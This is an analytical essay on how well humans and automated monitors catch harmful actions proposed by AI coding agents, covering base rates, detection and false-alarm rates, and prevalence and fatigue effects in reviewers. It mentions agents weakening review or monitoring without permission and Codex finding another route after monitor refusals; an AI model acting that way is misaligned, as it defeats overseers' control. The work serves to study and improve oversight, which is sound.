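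But the testers may have refused almost no harmless commands. In that case the monitor caught more harmful actions but also raised more false alarms, so whether it is better depends on how heavily false alarms are weighed against missed harmful actions. Preferring the testers would still require giving false alarms unusual weight. Suppose the testers raised no false alarms and the monitor raised them at the 3.9 percent rate that Wu and colleagues found. Among 10,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, the monitor would catch about 75 more harmful actions and block about 390 more harmless ones, or around five false alarms per extra catch. At Anthropic's own figure of 0.4 percent, there would be about one false alarm for every two extra catches.

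The outside evidence makes it very unlikely that a low threshold accounts for the whole gap. But it doesn't establish the monitor's false-alarm rate in August, because Anthropic had changed the monitor since March. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier for two weeks, and Anthropic then strengthened it. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic attributes this mainly to the extra context it gave the classifier, such as whether a code repository is public. That is plausible, but lowering the threshold could have produced the same fall. On the equal-width model, doing so would have raised the false-alarm rate from 0.4 to about 0.9 percent. Anthropic did not publish a new false-alarm rate with the new miss rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the classifier got better at distinguishing harmful actions from harmless ones or just became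 stricter.

### An approval game

In May 2026 Alex Wauters launched a browser game in which the player has 60 seconds to approve or deny a coding agent's commands. Within hours, a commenter in the Hacker News thread *Continue?* (Wirbelwind, 2026) had found that players could cheat by denying every request as fast as possible, which earned them the badge of "security-conscious engineer". Wirbelwind, the game's author, replied that the scoring no longer rewarded this.

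*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, covers more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. About 34 percent of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them. Of all players, 35.2 percent caught every threat, but only 20.8 percent did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. About four in ten of the players who caught every threat therefore blocked more than that. Another 7 percent of all players approved everything.

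Catching every threat was also easier than it sounds, because an average run of about ten decisions contained only three or four threats. A player with a two-in-three chance of catching each threat would catch all of them in a three-threat run about 30 percent of the time.

Players missed some kinds of threat much more often than others:

| Kind of threat | Example | Miss rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Obviously destructive | Deleting the whole file system | 11.7% |
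| Lasting changes to the machine | Adding a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Contacting an unknown server | 33.4% |
| Reaching beyond the project | Reading stored cloud passwords | 35.0% |

Players blocked 88.3 percent of the obviously destructive commands (they missed the other 11.7 percent), close to the monitor's 89 percent in Anthropic's experiment. But they also blocked `rm -rf dist/` 45 percent of the time, though it only deletes a folder of build output, which developers often do before building again. Many players seem to have reacted more to `rm -rf`, which deletes without asking, than to what it would delete. Using 88.3 percent as the hit rate and 45 percent as the false-alarm rate gives a d′ of only about 1.3. This figure is rough, since the two rates cover different commands.

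Players also often blocked two other safe commands. They blocked 59 percent of requests to point the package installer at a company's internal server and 43 percent of requests to stop a process occupying a network port.

The threat that players missed most often, `npm run analyze`, looks routine. It runs a script stored in the project, and in the game that script sent data to an outside server. Players approved it 64.7 percent of the time, even though the script's text appeared in the log just above the prompt. They missed the game's three threats of this type 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 28.4 percent for its other data-stealing attacks. A player who judged only the command would have had to refuse many ordinary scripts to catch these threats.

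Wauters describes the project as "just a game and not an academic study". The players selected themselves, and one person could play many times. scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* mentions that some people submitted invented scores, including one of 465 commands reviewed in 60 seconds. The game also froze for a couple of seconds after each mistake, which real permission prompts do not do. Wauters thinks the time pressure is similar to the pressure to ship software quickly, but accepts that the share of threats is different from that in real work. A player who approved a command without looking had about a one-in-three chance of letting a threat through, and the chance is far smaller in everyday work.

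## What the base rate does to the numbers

In Wauters's game, about one command in three is a threat. Agents in real use propose harmful actions far less often. This difference changes several of the figures people quote about a reviewer, even if the reviewer treats each action the same way. To isolate this effect, suppose a reviewer's detection and false-alarm rates stay fixed as harmful actions become rarer. This may not hold for people, who can become less watchful when danger is rare.

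### From detection rate to precision

A detection rate is the chance that the reviewer blocks an action, given that it is harmful. Someone looking at a blocked action wants to know the chance that it is harmful, given that the reviewer blocked it. Bayes' rule converts one into the other, and we can derive the rule by counting.

Call the base rate p, the detection rate D and the false-alarm rate F. Among N actions, p × N are harmful, and the reviewer catches p × D × N of them. The other (1 − p) × N are harmless, and the reviewer blocks (1 − p) × F × N of those. Precision is catches divided by all blocks, so N cancels:

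precision = p × D ÷ (p × D + (1 − p) × F)

Take a monitor with 83 percent detection and 0.4 percent false alarms, the rates Anthropic published in March for auto mode's full pipeline, and give it a million actions:

| Base rate | Harmful actions | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 2 | 500,000 | 415,000 | 85,000 | 2,000 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 8,300 | 1,700 | 3,960 | 68% |
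| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 2% |

The monitor catches 83 percent of harmful actions in every row. But when half the actions are harmful, nearly every block is correct, and when 1 in 10,000 is harmful, 49 of every 50 blocks are mistakes.

Dividing catches by false alarms gives a version that is easier to use:

catches ÷ false alarms = (p ÷ (1 − p)) × (D ÷ F)

For this monitor, D ÷ F is about 208, so most of its blocks are correct as long as there are fewer than 208 harmless actions for each harmful one. When 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful, catching every harmful action would raise precision only from 2.0 to 2.4 percent, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 4 percent.

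As harmful actions become rarer, they make up a smaller share of the actions that the monitor approves. That share is about 15 percent when half of all actions are harmful, and about 1 in 59,000 when 1 in 10,000 actions are harmful.

There are only hints about which row is closest to real work. According to Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*, the company's monitor blocks fewer than 1 in 1,000 actions in day-to-day use and catches 93 percent of high-severity failures in tests. If it catches the same share in ordinary use, high-severity actions can't be much more common than 1 in 1,000. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of agents weakening review or monitoring without permission in 1.9 percent of sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset. If every session had 100 actions and each affected session had one severe action, the rate per action would be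 about 1 in 5,000.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Computer security researchers ran into this problem in the 1990s with programs that search a network's logs for signs of a break-in. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gave the first full statement of the problem in that field. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) also credits Axelsson with first publishing the argument. Paul Helman and Gunar Liepins had studied the theoretical limits of intrusion detection in 1993, but they did not estimate how common intrusions were.

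Axelsson imagined a small installation with a few dozen computers that produces a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million (1 in 50,000) belong to an intrusion. He then calculated precision at several false-alarm rates:

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
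| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | about 2% |

The large drop in detection between the first two rows lowers precision by only eight points. A false-alarm rate a hundred times higher makes nearly every alarm false. Axelsson concluded that these systems were limited by their ability to suppress false alarms rather than to recognise intrusions.

The number of false alarms depends on the unit here too. Axelsson grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 events means 100 false alarms a day against at most two real ones. Axelsson's journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compares the requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, although a few came close to what he required. He advised judging false alarms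 against the number of expected detections. By that standard, the monitor in the million-action example has 48 false alarms per catch at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, which sounds much worse than a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent.

Axelsson's argument depends on who receives the alarms. His installation had one security officer, who probably had other duties and would soon learn to ignore an alarm that was usually wrong. He acknowledged that nobody had tested this in intrusion detection, and he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Auto mode sends its refusals to the agent instead, so the 4,000 false alarms in the example are 4,000 retries in a million actions, which may be tolerable. Axelsson's concern applies fully if a company sends every block to a person.

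### What an approval rate can and cannot show

The approval rate also depends on the base rate:

approval rate = 1 − p × D − (1 − p) × F

If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent of actions, while a reviewer who catches nothing and raises no false alarms approves 100 percent. These rates differ by only 0.1 percentage points, so at low base rates the approval rate mostly measures how often the reviewer refuses harmless actions.

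Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accept 93 percent of permission prompts, and in August it gave the figure as 97 percent. Users were refusing 70 of every 1,000 prompts by the first figure and 30 by the second. If one action in every 1,000 was harmful, at least 69 of the 70 refusals, or 29 of the 30, were of harmless actions, and a perfect reviewer would have refused only one. Users may have been paying close attention and refusing some harmless commands they disliked, or they may have been approving nearly everything without much thought, including the harmful action.

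A high approval rate limits how many harmful actions people can have caught only if such actions are common enough. If 10 percent of prompts were for harmful actions, people who approved 97 percent of prompts could have caught at most 30 percent of the harmful ones. People with a 97 percent approval rate must have missed some harmful actions if more than 3 percent of prompts were for them. At a 93 percent approval rate, the threshold is 7 percent. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which weakens its inference that users click by reflex. The experiment with 1,053 testers is much better evidence of inattention. The rise from 93 to 97 percent doesn't show that users became more careless, because newer models could have proposed fewer commands that users disliked.

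OpenAI's snapshot of Auto-review, in which the monitor refused 7 of 720 requests, has the same limitation. Trębacz and colleagues also measured Auto-review on a sample of requests from March 2026 that users had approved, and it approved 99.1 percent of them. If those requests were all harmless, the false-alarm rate was 0.9 percent, and we should expect six or seven refusals in the snapshot even if none of its requests was harmful.

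The seven refused requests could also all have been harmful, because some of the requests that users approved in March may have been harmful. Codex found another route after four of the refusals, but this doesn't show whether they were justified, since it has to look for one after any refusal. Someone would have to examine the seven requests and a sample of the 713 approved ones to find out.

### The best threshold

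A precision of 2 percent sounds like a reason to make the monitor less strict. Whether it is depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Suppose that a reviewer has seen the evidence about an action and estimates that it is harmful with probability q. Approving it has an expected cost of q × (cost of a miss), and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × (cost of a false alarm). The rule in Provost and Fawcett's *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* is to raise the alarm when approving would cost more, that is, when

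q ÷ (1 − q) > cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss

The left side is the odds that the action is harmful after the reviewer has seen the evidence. By Bayes' rule, these equal the odds beforehand, p ÷ (1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often such evidence appears with harmful actions than with harmless ones. Substituting this and rearranging gives the best threshold:

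block when the likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer should block any action with more than about a 1 in 500 chance of being harmful. This threshold is the same at every base rate, but as harmful actions become rarer, it takes stronger evidence to reach it.

On a ROC curve, the likelihood ratio at the threshold is the slope of the curve at that point. The National Academies accordingly place the best setting where the slope matches the term for costs and prevalence. We can calculate this for the bell-curve model with a d′ of 3.61, the value for Anthropic's full pipeline, if a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm:

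| Base rate | Likelihood ratio needed | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 0.2 | 99% | 8.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 95% | 2.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 83% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 38% | 0.005% |

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the best setting is almost exactly the one Anthropic published. With this weighting of misses against false alarms, a monitor can be working as it should even though 98 percent of its blocks are wrong. At 1 in 100, the same setting would be best only if a miss were about five times as bad as a false alarm. The last row is the least reliable because it depends on the far tails of the curves, where nobody has measured them.

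Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, did a similar calculation for a detector modelled on one from a 1998 test sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. They assumed that a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm. The test had 43 attempted intrusions among 660,000 network sessions in a day, or about 1 in 15,000. At that rate, the best setting caught 72 percent of intrusions with a false-alarm rate of 0.015 percent.

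They also found base rates at which the detector was useless. If fewer than about 1 session in 15 million was an intrusion, the cheapest policy was to ignore every alarm. If more than about 1 in 140 was an intrusion, the cheapest policy was to treat every session as one. For a coding agent, the second policy would mean forbidding a whole class of actions, such as commands that touch a live database, instead of asking a reviewer to judge each one.

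### When the better reviewer changes

A change in the base rate can also reverse the ranking of two reviewers. *Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability* gives the example of a detector with two settings. The first detects 80 percent of intrusions with a 10 percent false alarm rate, and the second detects 90 percent with a 20 percent false alarm rate. If a missed intrusion and a false alarm are equally bad, the second setting is better only when more than half of the events are intrusions.

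Auto mode's two stages provide a more realistic case. If we apply Anthropic's March error rates for the fast filter and the full pipeline, and count a false alarm as one unit of cost and a miss as 500, a million actions cost:

| Base rate | Fast filter alone | Full pipeline |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 414,000 | 854,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 88,000 | 12,500 |

The filter alone costs half as much as the pipeline at the higher base rate and seven times as much at the lower one. They cost the same when about 1 action in 640 is harmful. A company that chose between them using a test with a high share of harmful actions could easily pick the wrong one. Because base rates and costs are often uncertain, Provost and Fawcett recommend keeping every classifier that would be best under some combination of the two, and choosing among them once the base rate and costs are known.

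The base rate also matters when comparing Anthropic's monitor with the testers if the testers raised no false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, the monitor would raise one false alarm for every two extra catches at a base rate of 1 in 100, about 53 for each extra catch at 1 in 10,000, and about 5,300 at 1 in a million. At 1 in 10,000, the monitor would still be the better choice for anyone willing to accept 53 retries to prevent one harmful action. At 1 in a million, the choice would depend on how bad the harm was.

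### Why tests contain so many harmful actions

Researchers rarely wait for harmful actions to occur on their own. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, they would need about 520,000 actions to find 52 harmful ones, the number in Anthropic's test of real overeager actions. To measure a detection rate near 83 percent to within five percentage points, they would need about 217 harmful actions, which would mean collecting and labeling roughly 2.2 million actions.

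Anthropic took its 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Trębacz and colleagues tested safety partly on artificial cases because OpenAI's internal traffic covers too few of the possible dangerous situations. Apollo Research inserted failures into real sessions to make a test set of 1,965 tool calls, and used a separate set of 7,500 ordinary calls to measure cost and delay.

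Adding harmful actions to a test in this way is called enrichment. It doesn't change the detection or false-alarm rates, because researchers calculate the first only from harmful actions and the second only from harmless ones. This holds only if the added actions are similar to harmful actions in real use and the reviewer behaves the same way when there are more of them. A program that judges each action separately should meet the second condition. Auto mode as a whole doesn't fully meet it, because it goes back to asking the user after repeated blocks, and a session with many harmful actions will reach that point sooner.

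Enriching a test with harmful actions changes precision, accuracy, the approval rate and the number of alarms per day. The 83 percent monitor would have a precision of 99.5 percent in a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions, but 2 percent at a company where 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is particularly misleading. Provost and Fawcett point out that if ordinary cases outnumber interesting ones by 999 to 1, a rule that labels every case ordinary is 99.9 percent accurate. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, the monitor is 99.6 percent accurate, which is lower than the 99.99 percent accuracy of approving every action.

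A small test can also make precision look better than it is. Apollo Research's monitor blocked none of the benign calls in the enriched set. Even if all 1,965 calls in the set had been benign, that result would still be compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 0.15 percent. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, that rate would mean about 16 false alarms for every harmful call caught, a precision of 6 percent.

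### The few labels that decide the result

When harmful actions are rare, a monitor's measured false-alarm rate depends on how someone labelled a small number of blocked actions. Anthropic's 0.4 percent comes from 10,000 tool calls, so the monitor blocked about 40. Sampling error alone gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.29 to 0.54 percent, but the labels could matter more. If all 40 blocked actions were harmless, the false-alarm rate is 0.4 percent. If 20 of them were harmful, the false-alarm rate is 0.2 percent, and the base rate of harmful actions among these employees' tool calls was at least 1 in 500. Anthropic does not say who labelled the blocked actions, or how.

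Estimates of the base rate have the same weakness. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a language model judged the sessions, and the researchers worried particularly about false positives among the severe cases. If a judge wrongly flagged 1 percent of innocent sessions, those false positives would make up about half of a 1.9 percent rate. The researchers therefore had a second model argue that each severe case was innocent and then decide whether to overturn the verdict. This removes some false positives, but it can't recover severe cases that the first judge missed.

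OpenAI has reported an even lower alarm rate for a different monitor, which reads its employees' coding sessions. According to IT Brief UK, about 1,000 conversations out of tens of millions triggered moderate-severity alerts over five months, and many of the alerts came from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. The apparent base rate could therefore change considerably depending on whether those tests are counted as real incidents. OpenAI also says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. That is encouraging, but it doesn't account for harmful conversations that both the employees and the monitor missed.

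## How rarity and repetition change the reviewer

The calculations so far assumed that a reviewer's detection rate stays the same as harmful actions become rarer. That is reasonable for a program but probably not for a person, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if each target is just as easy to see. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. If it applies to permission prompts, a test in which one command in three is harmful will overstate the share of harmful commands the same people would catch at work.

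### Rare targets in the laboratory and the clinic

Much of the recent work goes back to *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, a paper in *Nature* by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005). They showed people pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects and asked whether any of the objects was a tool. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when 1 picture in 100 did.

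Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, got much the same result from ten students who looked for a tool among as many as 18 separate objects. The students missed 10 percent of the tools when half the displays had one, 19 percent when 10 percent did, and 31 percent when 2 percent did. They could look for as long as they wanted. The researchers had told them when tools would be rare and warned them not to answer "absent" automatically, so a warning evidently isn't enough to prevent these misses.

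Students in a laboratory have little at stake. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists at work. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service. One of 14 radiologists read each case. The added cases raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3 percent to about 1 percent, and no radiologist reported recognising one. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours.

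The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six laboratory readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 were visible to someone who expected to find cancer.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. A false alarm in the laboratory did not bring a patient back for a second appointment, so readers had a reason to flag more cases there however common cancer was. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. This is a good reason to doubt that carelessness explains the difference, but it doesn't address the consequences of false alarms. They also explain why an experiment that varied only prevalence would be impractical. Clinicians would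 notice immediately if half their patients had cancer, and nobody could read the thousands of normal scans needed to bring the laboratory rate down to 1 percent.

Of these experiments, the one most similar to agent approval used email. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave people 300 simulated office emails, of which 1, 5 or 20 percent were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 percent rate. Each person saw only three attacks at that rate, so individual scores are very rough and the result depends on averaging over many people.

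Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox", in which a filter that removes most attacks makes the person behind it worse at catching the rest. A company that adds a human reviewer to a monitor could have the same problem. With the monitor's March error rates and one harmful action in 10,000, a person who double-checks approved actions would find that about one in 59,000 is harmful. For someone who reviews only the blocked actions, it would be about one in 50. The prevalence effect is a reason to send people the blocked actions, even though most of those are false alarms.

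### A higher threshold or a shorter look

One explanation of the effect is that people raise their threshold. If tools are rare, an ambiguous shape probably isn't a tool, and a person who knows this will want more evidence before answering "present". False alarms should then fall as misses rise, and they do. The last column is our calculation from the group averages:

| | Targets present | Misses | False alarms | d′ |
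|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fleck and Mitroff | 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 |
| | 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 |
| | 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 |
| Evans and colleagues, laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% | 1.8 |
| Evans and colleagues, clinic | about 1% | 30% | 20% | 1.4 |

The students' d′ was the same at all three rates, as expected if only their threshold changed. The match is partly luck, because the lowest false-alarm rate comes from about six errors in 9,800 displays. The radiologists' d′ was lower in the clinic, but 50 cancers are too few to show that they discriminated less well there.

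Raising the threshold isn't a mistake in itself, because under the cost formula from the previous section, rarer targets also require stronger evidence. When the base rate drops from 50 to 2 percent, the evidence must be 49 times stronger. Under the equal-width model, the students required evidence only about 19 times stronger. If they had followed the formula and weighed misses against false alarms as they did before, they would have missed even more tools. Evans and colleagues similarly say that caution about rare events is usually wise but may be the wrong habit in cancer screening, where a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

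A researcher who measures only discrimination can also miss a change of threshold. Evans and colleagues describe a 2003 radiology experiment in which David Gur's group found that prevalence did not affect the area under the ROC curve. That area covers every possible threshold, so it stays the same when a reader moves from one threshold to another. When Gur's group reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that the readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence.

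After many "absent" answers, people may also begin to give up before they have searched long enough to find a target, as Wolfe and colleagues suggested in 2005. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found evidence for both explanations in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*. When prevalence changed, so did the threshold and the time people took to answer "absent", while d′ and the time they took to find a target stayed the same. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that prevalence separately affects how much evidence people require about each item and when they quit. Eye-tracking results are consistent with the effect on quitting. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, radiologists' eyes never settle on the area around the tumour in more than a third of the cancers they miss.

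Fleck and Mitroff proposed a simpler explanation, that people see the target but respond too quickly. They let another ten students press a key to reverse their previous answer. Before corrections, these students missed 8, 19 and 27 percent of tools as tools became rarer. After corrections, they missed 4, 10 and 10 percent. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity doesn't raise the miss rate when people can correct themselves. With only ten students and a remaining rise from 4 to 10 percent, the study can't establish that, but hasty answers clearly caused many of the misses.

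Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, review earlier attempts to reduce the effect. They report that it was not eliminated by forcing people to wait before answering, or by showing them which parts of a display they had not yet looked at. An "Approve" button that stays grey for two seconds might therefore achieve little. An undo button is closer to what Fleck and Mitroff tested, but many actions are harmful because they cannot be undone.

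#### What people learn from feedback

Whether people raise or lower their threshold depends partly on whether they learn of their mistakes. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, showed people dots on a scale from purple to blue, and cut the share of blue dots from 50 to 10 percent partway through. People who were told after each answer whether they were right began calling fewer dots blue, while those who weren't told called more dots blue. Their ability to tell the colors apart hardly changed in either case.

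Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found a similar split in visual search. With feedback, 106 participants missed more targets when the share of displays with a target fell from 80 to 20 percent. Without feedback, 98 participants showed no reliable rise in misses but made more false alarms. Cox suggests that feedback convinces people that targets really are rare, while people without it suspect they are overlooking some. Fleck and Mitroff had told their students that tools would be rare, which would also explain why the students missed more rare tools without feedback.

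Someone who refuses a harmless command at a permission prompt finds out quickly, because the agent stalls or reports a problem, but someone who approves a harmful one may find out days later or never. This difference in feedback should push people towards approving, although none of these experiments tested its effect.

#### Rare kinds of target

Rarity can also make people miss one kind of target without affecting how well they find another. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. The rarest items may have been harder to see, but *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* cites several experiments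 with two kinds of target in the same session, in which people missed the rarer kind more often. General tiredness or haste should affect both kinds equally, so neither would explain the difference.

Becker and colleagues found something similar when they tried to reduce the effect. They mixed extra targets, followed by feedback, into a search for a letter T among Ls. Their 102 students found more of the real targets, with false alarms below 2.2 percent throughout. In later experiments with two possible targets, the extra trials mainly improved detection of whichever target they had contained most often. Eye tracking showed that the extra trials changed where people looked, but not how many items they inspected or how much evidence they required. If reading commands works the same way, a developer who has refused many force-pushes could still overlook a hidden scheduled task.

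Searching a picture is quite different from reading a permission prompt, where the command is a single line of text in plain sight. The commands in Anthropic's experiment were also clearly dangerous, and a person's threshold should matter most for ambiguous cases. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, and suggests that this may be because the task was fairly easy. A high threshold therefore seems less likely to explain why testers approve 86 percent of clearly dangerous commands than not reading the command, not understanding it, or not regarding it as their problem.

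### Rarity, tiredness and habit

People who write about agents often use "approval fatigue" to cover rarity, loss of attention over time and habituation, which have different remedies. For instance, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) write in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that frequent prompts cause approval fatigue and that users then often approve everything blindly.

Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist who studied radar watch-keeping in the 1940s, did the classic work on loss of attention. He had people watch a pointer tick round a dial for two hours and report when it occasionally made a double jump. Their detection rate fell within the first half hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. It depends on time on the task, and rest relieves it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signal in vigilance experiments is usually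 brief, whereas a scan stays in view until the expert moves on. A permission prompt also waits for an answer, so a momentary lapse shouldn't be enough to miss it. The prevalence effect, by contrast, can appear in sessions too short for much fatigue.

Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. It depends on how many similar prompts a person has seen, perhaps over months, and a prompt that looks different can bring attention back. Salerno and colleagues cite research finding that repeated exposure to browser warnings and security dialogues reduced attention. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a settled preference, because the user may just be worn out. Agents can let users make such approvals permanent. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't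 ask again" for shell commands.

Attentive reviewers can also miss harmful actions. Zhong and colleagues give another example of a routine command, `cargo build`, whose harm comes from a file the prompt doesn't show. A reviewer who learns that prompts rarely reveal anything useful may reasonably stop reading them.

### From 17 percent to 5 percent

In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length. Fatigue may well explain the difference in the testers' rates, but the published figures leave several other explanations open.

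Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people and don't show whether any individual became more likely to approve such a command over time. The comparison depends on how the experimenters chose when to swap in the command, but Anthropic says only that this happened "partway through each session".

If they made the swap after a fixed time, testers who approved quickly would have gone through more prompts by then, so the late group would contain more people who were careless from the start. As an invented example, suppose careful testers block 20 percent of dangerous commands and hasty testers block 4 percent throughout the session. If the early group is 80 percent careful and the late group 6 percent careful, the early group will block about 17 percent and the late group about 5 percent, even though no tester's attention has declined.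 I think sorting that extreme is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but milder sorting could account for part of the drop.

Choosing the dangerous command's position at random in advance would only partly help, because a tester whose session ends after 30 prompts can never see a command placed at prompt 50. The fairest comparison would be among testers who reached 50 prompts, between those who happened to get the dangerous command early and those who got it late.

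Even with perfect random assignment, the drop would have several possible causes. By prompt 51, a tester has worked longer than at prompt 5, seen more prompts that look alike, and gone longer without seeing a dangerous command. Loss of attention, habituation and rarity therefore all predict a decline, as does the wish to finish. Experimenters could separate these causes by giving some testers a break, changing the look of the prompt for others, and showing a third group a few extra dangerous commands.

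The monitor judged the same commands as the testers and did equally well throughout. If the late commands had been harder to recognise as dangerous, it would probably have missed more of them too, so the difference more likely lies in the testers.

Anthropic did not publish how many testers were in each group. If every tester was in one of the two groups, the overall rate of 13.6 percent would imply about 300 late testers, and the 95 percent interval for their true rate would be roughly 3 to 8 percent. If most testers were in intermediate positions and only 60 were late, the interval would be about 2 to 14 percent.

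The decline also explains very little of the gap between people and the monitor. If all 1,053 testers had blocked dangerous commands at the early rate of 17 percent, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143, while the monitor caught 937. Fresh reviewers might have done better than that early rate if months of clicking before the study had already made the testers less attentive.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who catches every harmful action up to a set number of reviews. After that, the detection rate falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20 percent. In this simulation, more human review made the system less safe. With a capacity of 25 reviews and a test set of 125 difficult actions, sending every action to the reviewer let 57 percent of the dangerous ones through, while sending 64 percent of actions let 42 percent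 through.

Turan says that this follows from the assumed decline and is not a finding about real people. The tester experiment suggests that the assumed catch rate starts too high. Anthropic's early testers caught 17 percent, which is less than Turan's reviewer catches even when most exhausted. If real reviewers are like the testers, saving their attention for a few important prompts won't help unless something else also makes them read those prompts.

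### The approval game as a contrast

Players of the approval game caught about 66 percent of threats, while the testers caught 13.6 percent. About 34 percent of the game's commands were threats. Rarity probably doesn't explain the whole difference of almost 53 percentage points, because in the three laboratory and clinic comparisons above, misses rose by 18 to 23 points between common and rare targets. The luggage game had a larger difference, 65 points, but it was between different items.

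There are plenty of other reasons for the players to have done better:

- The game scored them on catching dangerous commands, whereas the testers thought they were in a coding study.
- Players had no coding task to finish. A refusal cost them nothing if the command was dangerous.
- The pause after each mistake gave players immediate feedback, whereas a tester's mistake had no visible consequence.
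- Players chose to take part, could play repeatedly and saw a different set of commands.
- Some players blocked nearly everything, which raised the average detection rate.

The time pressure in the game should have worked in the other direction.

The game also shows a small decline in detection within its 60 seconds. scalex.dev grouped the runs by how many commands the player completed and left out players who blocked everything. In every group, the miss rate fell over the first couple of commands and rose again towards the end. Without this grouping, fast players would be overrepresented in the later positions, a problem that may also affect Anthropic's two figures. But a minute is too short for the kind of decline that Mackworth studied. The game's author suggests that players may have hurried to fit in more commands before time ran out.

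### Whether monitors change too

A language model that judges each action in a fresh call carries nothing over from earlier calls except what the program puts in its input. It can't get tired or used to the prompts, so we should expect its detection rate to stay flat over a session. The main thing that could change is the input, because long sessions contain more messages and tool calls, and the relevant detail could get lost among them. Anthropic's flat rate is some evidence against this for sessions of 50 or more prompts, if the monitor received the whole session, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did.

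The flat rate does not show how the monitor responds to rarity, because every session had one dangerous command. If each call is separate, the monitor cannot detect that harmful actions have become rarer unless the history in its input reveals it. But a monitor's instructions or training examples can still shape its estimate of how common harm is. A model told that one action in 10,000 is harmful might approve borderline commands that it would block if told that half are.

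Experimenters could easily test this by giving a monitor the same labelled actions several times, changing only the base rate stated in its instructions, and recording misses and false alarms each time. They could also put many actions into one call and vary the share that are harmful, since the model could then compare them. If misses rose and false alarms fell as the stated base rate dropped, the monitor would be shifting its threshold much as people do.

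Developers can also shift a monitor's threshold. When harmful actions are rare, most complaints developers receive will be about harmless commands that the monitor blocked, and few users will report a harmful command that it let through. A team that adjusts the monitor's instructions in response to complaints could gradually make it more permissive, even though the model has no memory of its mistakes.

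## Who reviewed, what they were told and what they were shown

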